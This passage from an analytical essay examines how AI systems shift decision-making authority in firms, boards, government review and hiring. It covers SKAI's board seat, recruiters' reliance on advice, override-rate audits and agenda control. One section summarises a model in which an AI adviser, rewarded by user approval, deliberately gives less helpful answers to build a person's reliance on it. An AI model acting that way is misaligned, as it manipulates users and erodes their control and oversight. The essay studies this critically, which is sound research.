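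The comparison measures labour. To know how the number of deciders changed, we would need to know how many of the 2,000 had any say over a strike. Most of them probably collected, sorted and passed on information and had no right to approve anything. If a strike needed the agreement of a commander, an intelligence officer and a lawyer both before and after the change, the minimal coalition stayed at three people even though the staff shrank by 99%.

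But the right to approve a strike is formal authority, and some of the others may have had real authority. An analyst who concludes that a vehicle in a photograph is a school bus has in effect taken it off the list, because no commander will be shown it as a target. The larger cell may have contained dozens or hundreds of people who made such judgements, though the staffing figures don't show how many. If software now makes these judgements, far fewer people affect the outcome, even though the same officers sign the orders.

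Civilian employers can also cut many jobs without removing a decider. Nathanael Fast, who studies power at the University of Southern California, says in Melbourne Business School's *How will AI shape organisational power dynamics?* that some companies are giving language models to middle and senior staff instead of hiring interns or graduates. A firm seldom needs new graduates' agreement before it can act, so if it stops hiring graduates, its current minimal coalitions stay the same, whatever happens to the supply of experienced staff later.

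### Staff who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues' point about dependence on people also covers staff who have no say in a decision but could refuse to carry it out. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups applies it to governments and armies. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, the leader no longer needs to persuade them.

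Involving fewer people in a plan could make it less likely that anyone refuses to carry it out, even if each person is as willing to refuse as before and the formal right to decide has not moved. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of everyone involved, and each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing. The chance that at least one person refuses is 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20.

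The result depends heavily on assuming that everyone is indispensable. If the group of 2,000 can manage without any ten of its members, it takes eleven refusals to stop the plan, and the chance of that is less than one in 100,000. Large organisations usually can replace a few people, and they often divide work so that few employees know the whole plan. But refusals are not independent. One person's objection can encourage others or reach a journalist, so a single refusal may have a larger effect than calculated.

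Cutting staff can also make the remaining people harder to replace. If 20 specialists run a complex system, each probably knows more about its purpose than a typical member of a staff of 2,000 would, and the organisation would have more trouble continuing without them. Their refusals would be rarer but more effective. This protection disappears if the software can run without them or if a leader can fill their posts with loyal people, since finding 20 loyal people is much easier than finding 2,000.

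Staff refusal is not always good for the people an organisation serves, because employees can block a safety reform as well as a fraud. The argument is therefore a reason to keep some people who can refuse, but it does not show that having more of them is always better. Developers can also build software to refuse instructions, but that check then depends on the developer and on anyone who can change the system's settings.

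Besides listing approvers, an organisation that wants to track this kind of influence would need to know whose work each plan depends on and how quickly it could replace those people.

### Generative AI and AI-led research

The studies of firms that use data on robots, ERP and predictive analytics all cover years before generative AI, which can draft documents, write code and carry out longer tasks. Much of the discussion of how generative AI affects authority still rests on argument rather than data. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI Is shifting power left*, Yoav Ziv, the chief executive of an AI company, argues that it moves power from specialist departments to the people closest to the work. He says legal, finance and IT departments have influence because only they can do certain things well. In his example, a product manager who can draft an acceptable contract with an AI tool no longer has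 to go through the legal department.

This is the nurse's case from Bloom and colleagues' theory, except that expertise, rather than information, becomes easier to get. Ziv has a commercial interest in the claim and offers no data for it, but he points to a precedent in software development, where programmers now test much of their own code and quality-assurance teams have moved from checking each product to setting standards.

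If he is right, authority would move down the hierarchy while the number of deciders fell. Suppose a contract used to need agreement from both the product manager and a lawyer, and the product manager can now send it out alone. The minimal coalition has shrunk from two people to one. The product manager has more freedom and no executive has gained any authority, but the lawyer has lost a veto and the firm has lost a second opinion on every contract. If the legal department writes the rules that the tool follows, it keeps some influence over contracts in general but no longer judges each one.

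Asking employees whether they feel more powerful would be a poor way to measure such changes. Fast says people feel more agency when they use language models to find information and make decisions, but he does not equate this with having more power. A worker may feel more in control of a task and still worry that the employer will soon not need anyone to do it.

Some of the most recent figures come from AI companies reporting on their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system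 that completes well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

These statements are compatible, because a company can let a system lead projects that people have chosen. Anthropic's figure is a share of work, and decisions are not spread evenly over work, so a quarter of the projects might contain very few of the choices that matter, or most of them. Whether people still decide also depends on what supervision involves. A supervisor who reads the plan and sometimes changes it still helps decide, but one who approves whatever the system proposes may have only formal authority. In any case, the ratings would need a check that doesn't rely on Anthropic's own models.

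OpenAI's statement doesn't show how many people set the priorities. It would be true whether several hundred researchers debated them or three executives chose them. It also covers only the choice of what to study. Researchers make many other decisions during a project, such as which experiment to run next, when to give up on an idea and which results to trust. Either company could find out whether fewer people now make these decisions by sampling recent projects, listing everyone who could have stopped or redirected each one, and doing the same for similar projects from before its systems took on this work.

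## When does an automated system become one of the deciders?

Software may belong on a list of everyone who could have stopped a decision. Its role is easy to see when an organisation gives it a seat or a title, as a few have done since 2024, but harder to see when people hold all the seats and sign whatever the system recommends.

### Seats and titles

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's national wealth fund and owns many of the country's largest state companies. In October 2025 it presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent voting member of its board of directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a neural network that analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI is based on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of SKAI's first board meeting,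 *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said at a government briefing that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI produces an opinion on each one and votes accordingly. That makes 18 to 42 votes in total. The BAQ.KZ news report *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes him as saying that SKAI voted for practically everything, as the other members did. Few of its votes can therefore have changed an outcome.

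The seat could still matter in a close vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page lists seven people besides SKAI: the prime minister, who chairs the board; an assistant to the president; the fund's chief executive; and four independent directors. If motions pass by a simple majority of all members, the four independent directors could pass one by themselves on a board of seven. Adding SKAI raises the threshold to five votes, so they would also need SKAI or one of the other three.

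It is doubtful whether SKAI's vote counts in law. In January 2026 an association of minority shareholders published a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator, which the Russian news agency TASS covered in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can be a director, that this rule binds every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. If the regulator is right, the board has seven valid votes and the independent directors still have a majority. But the fund seems to have kept SKAI on its board. A stock exchange notice from May, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), says the board has eight members, which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted.

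Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) was more cautious. In February 2024 it made Aiden Insight, a system developed by the technology company G42, a non-voting observer on its board. Under the rules, an observer is not part of any decisive coalition, so the system can influence decisions only if the directors act on its output.

Albania's state IT agency developed Diella with Microsoft as a virtual assistant for the government's public services website. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister responsible for public procurement. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so a person remains answerable for whatever it does. Diella's power over a tender depends on whether officials can award a contract against its assessment, and whether they ever do, rather than on its title.

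### Approval without a meeting

An organisation can hand over decisions much less formally. Suppose a company lets software pay any invoice below 1,000 dollars that matches an order, and sends larger invoices to two managers. For small invoices, the system is a minimal coalition of one and the human share is zero. For large invoices, the two managers form the minimal coalition.

How much the company has delegated depends on whether it counts payments or money. Suppose it receives 900 small invoices a month, averaging 200 dollars, and 100 large ones, averaging 20,000. If the system decides only the small ones, it decides 90% of the payments but 8% of the money. If the company then raises the limit to 10,000 dollars, and this covers 60 of the large invoices, averaging 5,000, the system decides 96% of the payments and 22% of the money. The company only has to change one number in the settings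 to do this, and nobody's position changes.

The managers can lower the limit again, so they keep authority over the arrangement as a whole. But they no longer judge individual cases below it, and other people can influence which cases those are. For example, a supplier can remove the managers from the decision on a 1,500-dollar bill by splitting it in two.

Samruk-Kazyna also has plans of this more ordinary kind. Its chief executive told a government meeting in January 2026 that within two years 70% of management decisions would involve AI, as reported in Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*. "Involve" could mean that a system approves the decision alone or that a manager glances at its summary, so the 70% figure would cover very different amounts of delegation.

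### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In most organisations a person still makes the final decision. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested how the quality of a system's advice affects how such people use it. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to review 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured its respondents' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answer in every case.

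Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a system or with one that was correct about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told them how accurate their system was and offered a bonus of up to 20 dollars for their own accuracy. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback. The results below are estimates, adjusted for differences between the recruiters, and cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

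| Accuracy of the system | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

A model in the same paper explains why better advice might lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking an application carefully, but she dislikes the effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the system is right 85% of the time, she checks, and all her decisions are correct. If it is right 92% of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she accepts its advice and 8% of her decisions are wrong. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's argument that a superior has least reason to check a well-informed adviser.

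The experiment only partly supports this. The difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect systems was one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, the group with the weaker system did better by about 0.2 points, a result on the border of statistical significance. The difference in time is much clearer, but recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those with no system, and the number of times people clicked to see more of an application hardly varied between the groups. So the best-supported finding is that the weaker system made people slow down, rather than that the better one made them careless. A later summary, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy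 figures.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters with the 85% system would have made far better decisions if they had accepted every recommendation, so he thinks employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the systems differed in how they were described to recruiters as well as in accuracy. For example, one was said to perform "very well" and the other "well", so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters reacted to. He expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the result for time, but not the one for accuracy.

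The near-perfect system raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 percentage points and that of experienced recruiters by 11, because the experienced ones were more inclined to rely on their own judgment. With the 75% system, experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit. An employer therefore can't assume that a more experienced reviewer will be the better check on every system.

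### Human review in government

Governments often require a person to review a system's recommendations. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the American states building rules for public-sector AI, which include inventories, impact assessments and mandatory human review. He argues that such rules can establish that a reviewer is present without establishing that the reviewer exercises any judgement.

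Spatola, a social psychologist, bases this partly on his own experiments. He found that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When a system then began giving wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for these effects. It also cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce excessive reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. An official who has many files to process, each with a ten-page explanation, has little reason to read the explanations.

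If Spatola is right about reliance, an agency that tests its reviewers in the first month could get a reassuring result that no longer holds a year later.

### An adviser that gains influence with use

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns growing reliance into a mathematical model. An AI can only give advice, and a person is always free to ignore it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of the time that she does what it advises. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. From one round to the next, her reliance changes as follows:

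$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

$\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, then stops checking because they are usually right. A year later the driver can't reconstruct the route alone, despite never having decided to hand over the navigation.

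The adviser in the model also has a motive. Its reward is the person's approval in each round, and a person who relies on it more second-guesses it less and rates it higher. It can either give the most helpful answer or give a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message costs the adviser 0.1 in approval now. If the person does not yet rely on it at all, the message raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before. The later gains add up to

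$$0.01\times\frac{0.95}{1-0.95}=0.19,$$

so the message pays. As the person becomes more reliant, each further message has less independence left to remove, and its gain shrinks. If reliance never fades, the adviser stops after 64 such messages, when the person follows it 47% of the time.

Suppose a reset erases the accumulated reliance at the end of every session, so that the gains must come within the session. Over 15 rounds they total 0.097, less than the cost of 0.1, and the adviser never tries to build reliance. Over 16 rounds they total 0.102, and it does. The same adviser with the same reward behaves differently because the relationship is one round longer. Oberman concludes that a single check at launch cannot limit how much influence an adviser later acquires. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose through reliance, and a short enough reset removes the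 motive to build it, but neither undoes the effects of advice she has already followed.

The model is not based on data, and it fits some systems better than others. A chatbot whose developer trains it on users' ratings might have such a motive. A credit score probably doesn't, because its developer rewards correct predictions. Oberman also leaves out people who treat advice as evidence and form their own plan from it, as a good reviewer does. But reliance can also grow when the adviser has no motive, because its advice is usually good. The system may then become one of the deciders gradually, so an organisation would have to keep measuring how much people rely on it.

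### What override rates can show

The obvious measure is the *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject or change. A low rate may mean that nobody is paying attention, or that the system is usually right, so attentive people would agree with it too.

A high override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could ignore the results, and those who more often chose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one hired people who left sooner. Managers may want more from employees than that they stay, but the study gives little support to the idea that frequent overriding reflects better judgement.

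Dell'Acqua's figures lead to a similar conclusion. Recruiters with the 85% system overrode about 26% of its recommendations. If the system was right on 85% of the applications they saw, they must have corrected a wrong recommendation in about 8% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in about 18%. Recruiters with the 75% system overrode 47% of its recommendations, and made almost exactly as many good overrides as bad ones.

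This calculation is possible because Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. An organisation usually doesn't, but it can plant recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 ordinary recommendations a month and override 20 of them. The organisation plants 50 wrong recommendations in each office and has specialists confirm in advance that 500 others are right.

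| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendations overridden | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 of 500 | 10 of 500 |

Reviewers in both offices override 2% of recommendations, but only those in office A are catching errors. Reviewers in office B override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, as they would if they picked files at random.

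The test also gives an estimate of how often the real system is wrong. Let $r$ be the ordinary override rate, $s$ the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, $f$ the share of right recommendations that they override, and $w$ the system's unknown error rate. Overrides come from both kinds of recommendation, so $r = sw + f(1-w)$, which gives

$$w=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

For office A, the error rate is $(0.02-0.004)/(0.8-0.004)$, or about 2%. The system makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 files, and the reviewers catch 16 of them. For office B, $s$ and $f$ are equal, so the formula divides by zero. Reviewers there override right and wrong decisions at the same rate, so the override rate would be the same whether the system was wrong on 1% of the files or on 20%.

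Both offices have the same formal rules, and a person signs every decision. In office A, a person usually has to find a bad recommendation convincing before it takes effect. This is almost never necessary in office B, so the system there is in practice a minimal coalition of one, able to determine the outcome by itself.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Somebody also has to withdraw the planted recommendations that reviewers miss before those recommendations harm anyone. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers who notice a loan to a dead applicant may still miss an overstated income.

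Asking reviewers whether they trust the system would be easier but much less informative. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes research in which people who rated an AI as poor still shifted their hiring decisions towards its biased recommendations, by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions where the bias was severe.

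### When the system does better alone

If reviewers correct few errors and introduce new ones, an organisation may be tempted to remove them, as Collins recommends. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) find that whether this improves decisions depends on how much of the system's information the reviewer already has, and on whether she recognises the overlap.

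One of their examples is a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. Based on one flag alone, the chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. A hospital that treats patients only when the chance of disease is above 50% therefore needs both flags, so the minimal coalition for treatment is the doctor and the AI.

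But suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray. The second flag then adds nothing, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the second flag for independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In their model, the person knows her own accuracy and the system's, but treats the system's information as independent of her own.

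The general model measures information by its *precision*, which is higher when an estimate is less noisy. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's own information and $\tau_A$ that of the system's. Let $T$ be the sum of these three precisions, and $\lambda$ the share of the system's information that the person already has. The expected squared error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ for the person alone and $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$ for the system alone. For a person who uses the system but neglects the overlap, it is

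$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right).$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when $\lambda$ is zero. The table gives the errors when half of the system's information overlaps with the person's and both $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are 1.

| Who decides | System as precise as the person | System 1.8 times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
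| System alone | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| Person with system, neglecting overlap | 0.444 | 0.388 |
| Person with system, combining correctly | 0.429 | 0.355 |

A person who combines the information correctly never does worse than the system alone, because she has everything it has and perhaps more. A person who neglects the overlap does better than the system only while it is fairly weak. With these numbers, the system alone does better once it is 1.41 times as precise as she is alone. That threshold rises to 2.56 times if only a quarter of the system's information overlaps with hers, and falls to 1.11 times if two thirds does. If more than three quarters overlaps, her judgment with the system's help is never the best choice. A weak system can also make her judgment worse than it would be without it. If two thirds of the information overlaps, this happens whenever the system is less than two thirds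 as precise as she is alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But in their model, a system can only draw on the information it has access to, and some of what a loan officer sees in a shop may never reach the bank's software. If enough relevant information is missing, the system may never get to the threshold.

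The model also includes only error, while an organisation might accept slightly worse decisions to have a person who can explain them to a customer or be responsible for them in court. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in real workplaces, which Amin and colleagues list as future work. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the 85% system would have done better on its own than the recruiters who used it, as the model predicts for a strong system, but his results can't show whether double-counting was the reason.

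They suggest changing the advice before removing the person. A developer could train the system to predict what people tend to miss, and an interface could separate what is new in a recommendation from what the reviewer already knows. Both changes would raise the threshold and give people a useful part in the decision for longer.

### Whose vote does the system cast?

Even when a system clearly has a vote, it can be unclear who gained that vote. On one view, a system that faithfully serves its owner is like a proxy at a shareholders' meeting, so its vote belongs to the owner. In the same way, three of the five committee votes belonged to the executive who controlled those seats.

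SKAI fits this description fairly well. The government is the fund's only shareholder and appointed SKAI to the board, which the prime minister chairs. According to BAQ.KZ, Ospanov told the briefing that SKAI runs on the fund's own servers and uses a model owned by the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. If SKAI's vote ever stopped the four independent directors from passing a motion, the government would be the obvious beneficiary.

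An owner's wishes rarely settle how a system votes on a particular item. A system told to reject any project with an expected return below 12% has little freedom, as long as somebody else calculates the return, but one told to support whatever serves the fund's long-term interests has a great deal. Where the instructions leave room, the developer's training, the default settings and the data shape the vote. SKAI's data include board decisions going back to 2008, so its opinions may reflect the habits of directors who left years ago.

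Sharing a model among many organisations adds to this. If a hundred companies use the same one, an update by its developer could change votes on all their boards without any of the owners asking for it. Something similar could happen inside a single group. According to Profit.kz, Samruk-Kazyna plans to merge its AI assistants for procurement, finance, investment and other work into one SKAI assistant and, from 2026, to introduce these services in the companies it owns. An investment proposal could then reach the board partly drafted by software closely related to the AI member that votes on it.

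An organisation can test how much each party contributes. Suppose it reruns the system on 100 old board papers. If new instructions from the owner change 40 of the votes, and a new version of the model with the old instructions changes 15, then the owner and the developer both have influence, and the owner has more. The result would differ between systems, so neither view can be right about all of them.

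Whether the owner can predict the effects of rewriting the instructions also matters. An owner who knows roughly which votes will change is using the system to decide, while one who has no idea has formal authority over the vote but little real authority.

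## Do automated systems narrow the options before people choose?

Agenda control, one of the routes that Moon and Boudreaux distinguish, lets a system shape a decision without voting or recommending anything. Political theorists studied it, mostly in legislatures, long before anyone used software for it. Two of their standard examples show how much influence it can give someone who has no vote.

### The order of the votes

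Suppose three committee members rank three options as in the earlier example of circular preferences. From best to worst, member 1 ranks them A, B, C, member 2 ranks them B, C, A, and member 3 ranks them C, A, B. A majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The committee votes on one pair, and the winner then faces the remaining option.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
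|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that skips the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the winner, even though all three members vote honestly.

Members can vote tactically, but the order still decides the outcome. If the first vote is between A and B, members know that A would lose to C in the second vote and B would beat C, so they are in effect choosing between C and B. Member 1 votes against A, her own favourite, to avoid ending up with C, and B wins. By the same reasoning, starting with B and C leads to C, and starting with A and C leads to A. The person who sets the order can therefore choose the winner if they know how the members will vote.

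In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome, whatever policy is in force at the start. This holds even though she can't commit herself to later proposals and the voters foresee what she will do. The researchers' slides on the same work, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, specify that she has no vote and describe her power as "dictatorial".

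The three-member committee shows how this can happen. Option C is in force, and member 1, who sets the agenda and ranks the options A, B, C, has time for two proposals. She proposes A first. Members 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, so they could reject it. But member 3 knows that she would then propose B, his least preferred option, and that members 1 and 2 would pass it. He therefore votes for A, which passes.

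The theorem requires a condition on preferences that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. This condition holds when there are many possible policies, such as the many ways to divide a budget. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which is rarely true in real committees.

### One proposal against the status quo

In the late 1970s Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a simpler situation, in which voters can only accept a proposal or keep what they have. Suppose a committee is deciding how many millions to spend on maintenance, from 0 to 10, and each member prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. Current spending is 2. The median member wants 5, and as many colleagues want more than that as want less.

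A proposal for more spending passes if the median member prefers it to spending of 2. Her ideal is 5, so she will accept anything between 2 and 8. A proposer who wants 10 can therefore propose 7.9 and get it passed.

If the median member wants $m$ and current spending $q$ is lower, the proposer can obtain almost

$$2m-q.$$

The committee will accept up to 6 if current spending is 4, and up to 10 if there is no current spending. The proposer gains most when the existing arrangement is bad, because the committee will accept a lot to escape it. This advantage disappears if any member can amend the proposal, since 5 would beat every other amount in a head-to-head vote.

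A proposer can also get her way by proposing nothing. If spending is already 8 and she wants it to stay there, the committee never gets to vote for 5. Notes on adambrown.info about Cox and McCubbins's theory of legislative parties describe this as negative agenda control. In the theory, parties concentrate on controlling what comes to a vote, so they have less need to pressure members over how they vote. Most screening software has this kind of influence, because it can keep a job applicant from reaching a committee but can't make the committee hire anyone.

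Software can act as the proposer even though it has no preferences. A planning tool designed only to prevent breakdowns will produce a generous maintenance plan. Managers who see only that plan and last year's inadequate budget face the same choice as the median member.

### What coalition counts leave out

If all five members of the maintenance committee are people, the human share of its votes is 100% whether a person or a program writes the proposal, because the share covers only votes on proposals that reach the committee.

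One way to fix this is to ask who can get each possible amount adopted, including amounts that nobody proposed. Spending of 5 is adopted only if the proposer puts it forward and three members vote for it, so the proposer can veto every change. If the proposer is a program, the human share falls to 75%, the same as on a committee where a system has a formal veto.

This share is an improvement, but it does not measure how much the proposer gets. If current spending is 0 instead of 4, the amount the proposer can obtain rises from almost 6 to almost 10, but the share stays at 75%. The analyst also needs a list of the options nobody saw, and an organisation may not have one.

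### Filtering and ranking job applicants

The best field evidence comes from hiring, where employers often receive more applications than anyone can read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022.

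Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 people already in the job played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. The researchers treat these as rejected, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have reviewed them all. That is a reasonable assumption, but the data don't include employers' decisions, and some employers may have considered applicants who were not recommended.

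When employers use the same supplier, the results they see for an applicant are also linked. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. If the results had been independent, with 41.8% of applicants not recommended for each position, only about one in 6,000 would have been recommended for none. This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at several companies.

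The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections there matched what independent decisions would produce, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess is specific to centralised screening. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and someone poorly qualified for office work may be rejected ten times even if ten separate recruiters read the file. The shared supplier probably explains some of the 4%, but the comparison can't show how much.

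Bommasani and colleagues also reran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of jobs, applicants had to try 25 positions to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

A ranking, by contrast, leaves everyone on the list, though people may never get far down it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four researchers work. One involved 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The platform sent some directly to recruiters and invited the other 25,536 to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI. About a quarter completed it, and 287 met the platform's passing standard.

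Recruiters could choose any of the 25,536 candidates, but they ignored everyone who had not completed the interview and concentrated on those who had passed. Most of their attention went to about 1% of the candidates.

Each group of recruiters shortlisted 35 people. A hiring manager then interviewed all 70 without knowing which group had chosen them. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for those chosen with the AI interview. With so few finalists, the standard error was 11.8 points, so chance could account for the difference.

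The other experiment gives a clearer result because all 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the AI's report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by recruiters who had only the résumé and a résumé score. The standard error was 8.5 points. Aka and colleagues had no data on how well people later did the job. They expect smaller benefits for more experienced applicants, whose résumés reveal more.

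### Drafting the options and choosing the categories

Software that drafts options can narrow a choice without rejecting any. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT, and each person submitted one idea. They found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis and got the same main results. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed the experiments and found that ChatGPT made the ideas less diverse.

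Meincke and his colleagues compared whole sets of ideas produced with and without ChatGPT. The ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the group without ChatGPT was unique.

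A committee that picks the best of ten proposals benefits from variety as well as quality. If nine of the ten are versions of the same plan, the committee is really choosing between two. The experiments don't test this directly, because participants worked alone and nobody had to choose among their ideas. The models were also old. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4 gave more varied ideas than GPT-3.5 but still far fewer than people did. Some of the similarity came from participants typing similar requests, so an organisation could reduce it by varying the requests or using several models.

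The way a case is described can narrow a decision even earlier. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for example by measuring need as predicted cost or merit as a score. A hospital might offer extra care to patients with high predicted costs. Two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and has rarely used it, so his predicted cost is low. The doctors who allocate the extra care never consider him, because they choose only among patients with high predicted costs.

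Ji's argument is philosophical and offers no data, but the hiring study describes a real case. Employers influenced the pymetrics models mainly by choosing which current employees served as examples. This choice in effect defined a suitable applicant as someone who played the games as existing staff did. An employer that wanted a different kind of worker would have had to notice this definition and change it, because adjusting the cut-off would only have let in more or fewer people of the same kind.

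### Two experiments on individuals

Narrower choices can also lead to better decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people to play a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, while the others could spread fire to their neighbours. An AI trained on the game scored every possible move, and the player could choose only from the moves it scored highly.

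A setting, $\varepsilon$, controlled how much choice remained. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best move scored 1 and the worst 0, then offered every move within $\varepsilon$ of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. If four burning tiles scored 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, a setting of 0.1 would leave the first two, while a setting of 1 would leave all four.

Players did best when the setting was around 0.1. Their average reward, which fell with every tile that caught fire, was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31% higher than the AI's. The researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best, which may exaggerate the small advantage over the AI but would hardly affect the large advantage over people playing without restrictions.

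So people can contribute even when a system has removed most of their options. The players had to choose for themselves whenever more than one move remained, whereas a person who receives a single recommendation may defer to it. But this was one toy game with one player at a time, and the AI and the player had the same goal. In the maintenance example, the proposer's control over the options hurts the committee because their goals differ. The experiment therefore supports letting a system narrow the options when people agree on what counts as success and can check that the system pursues it.

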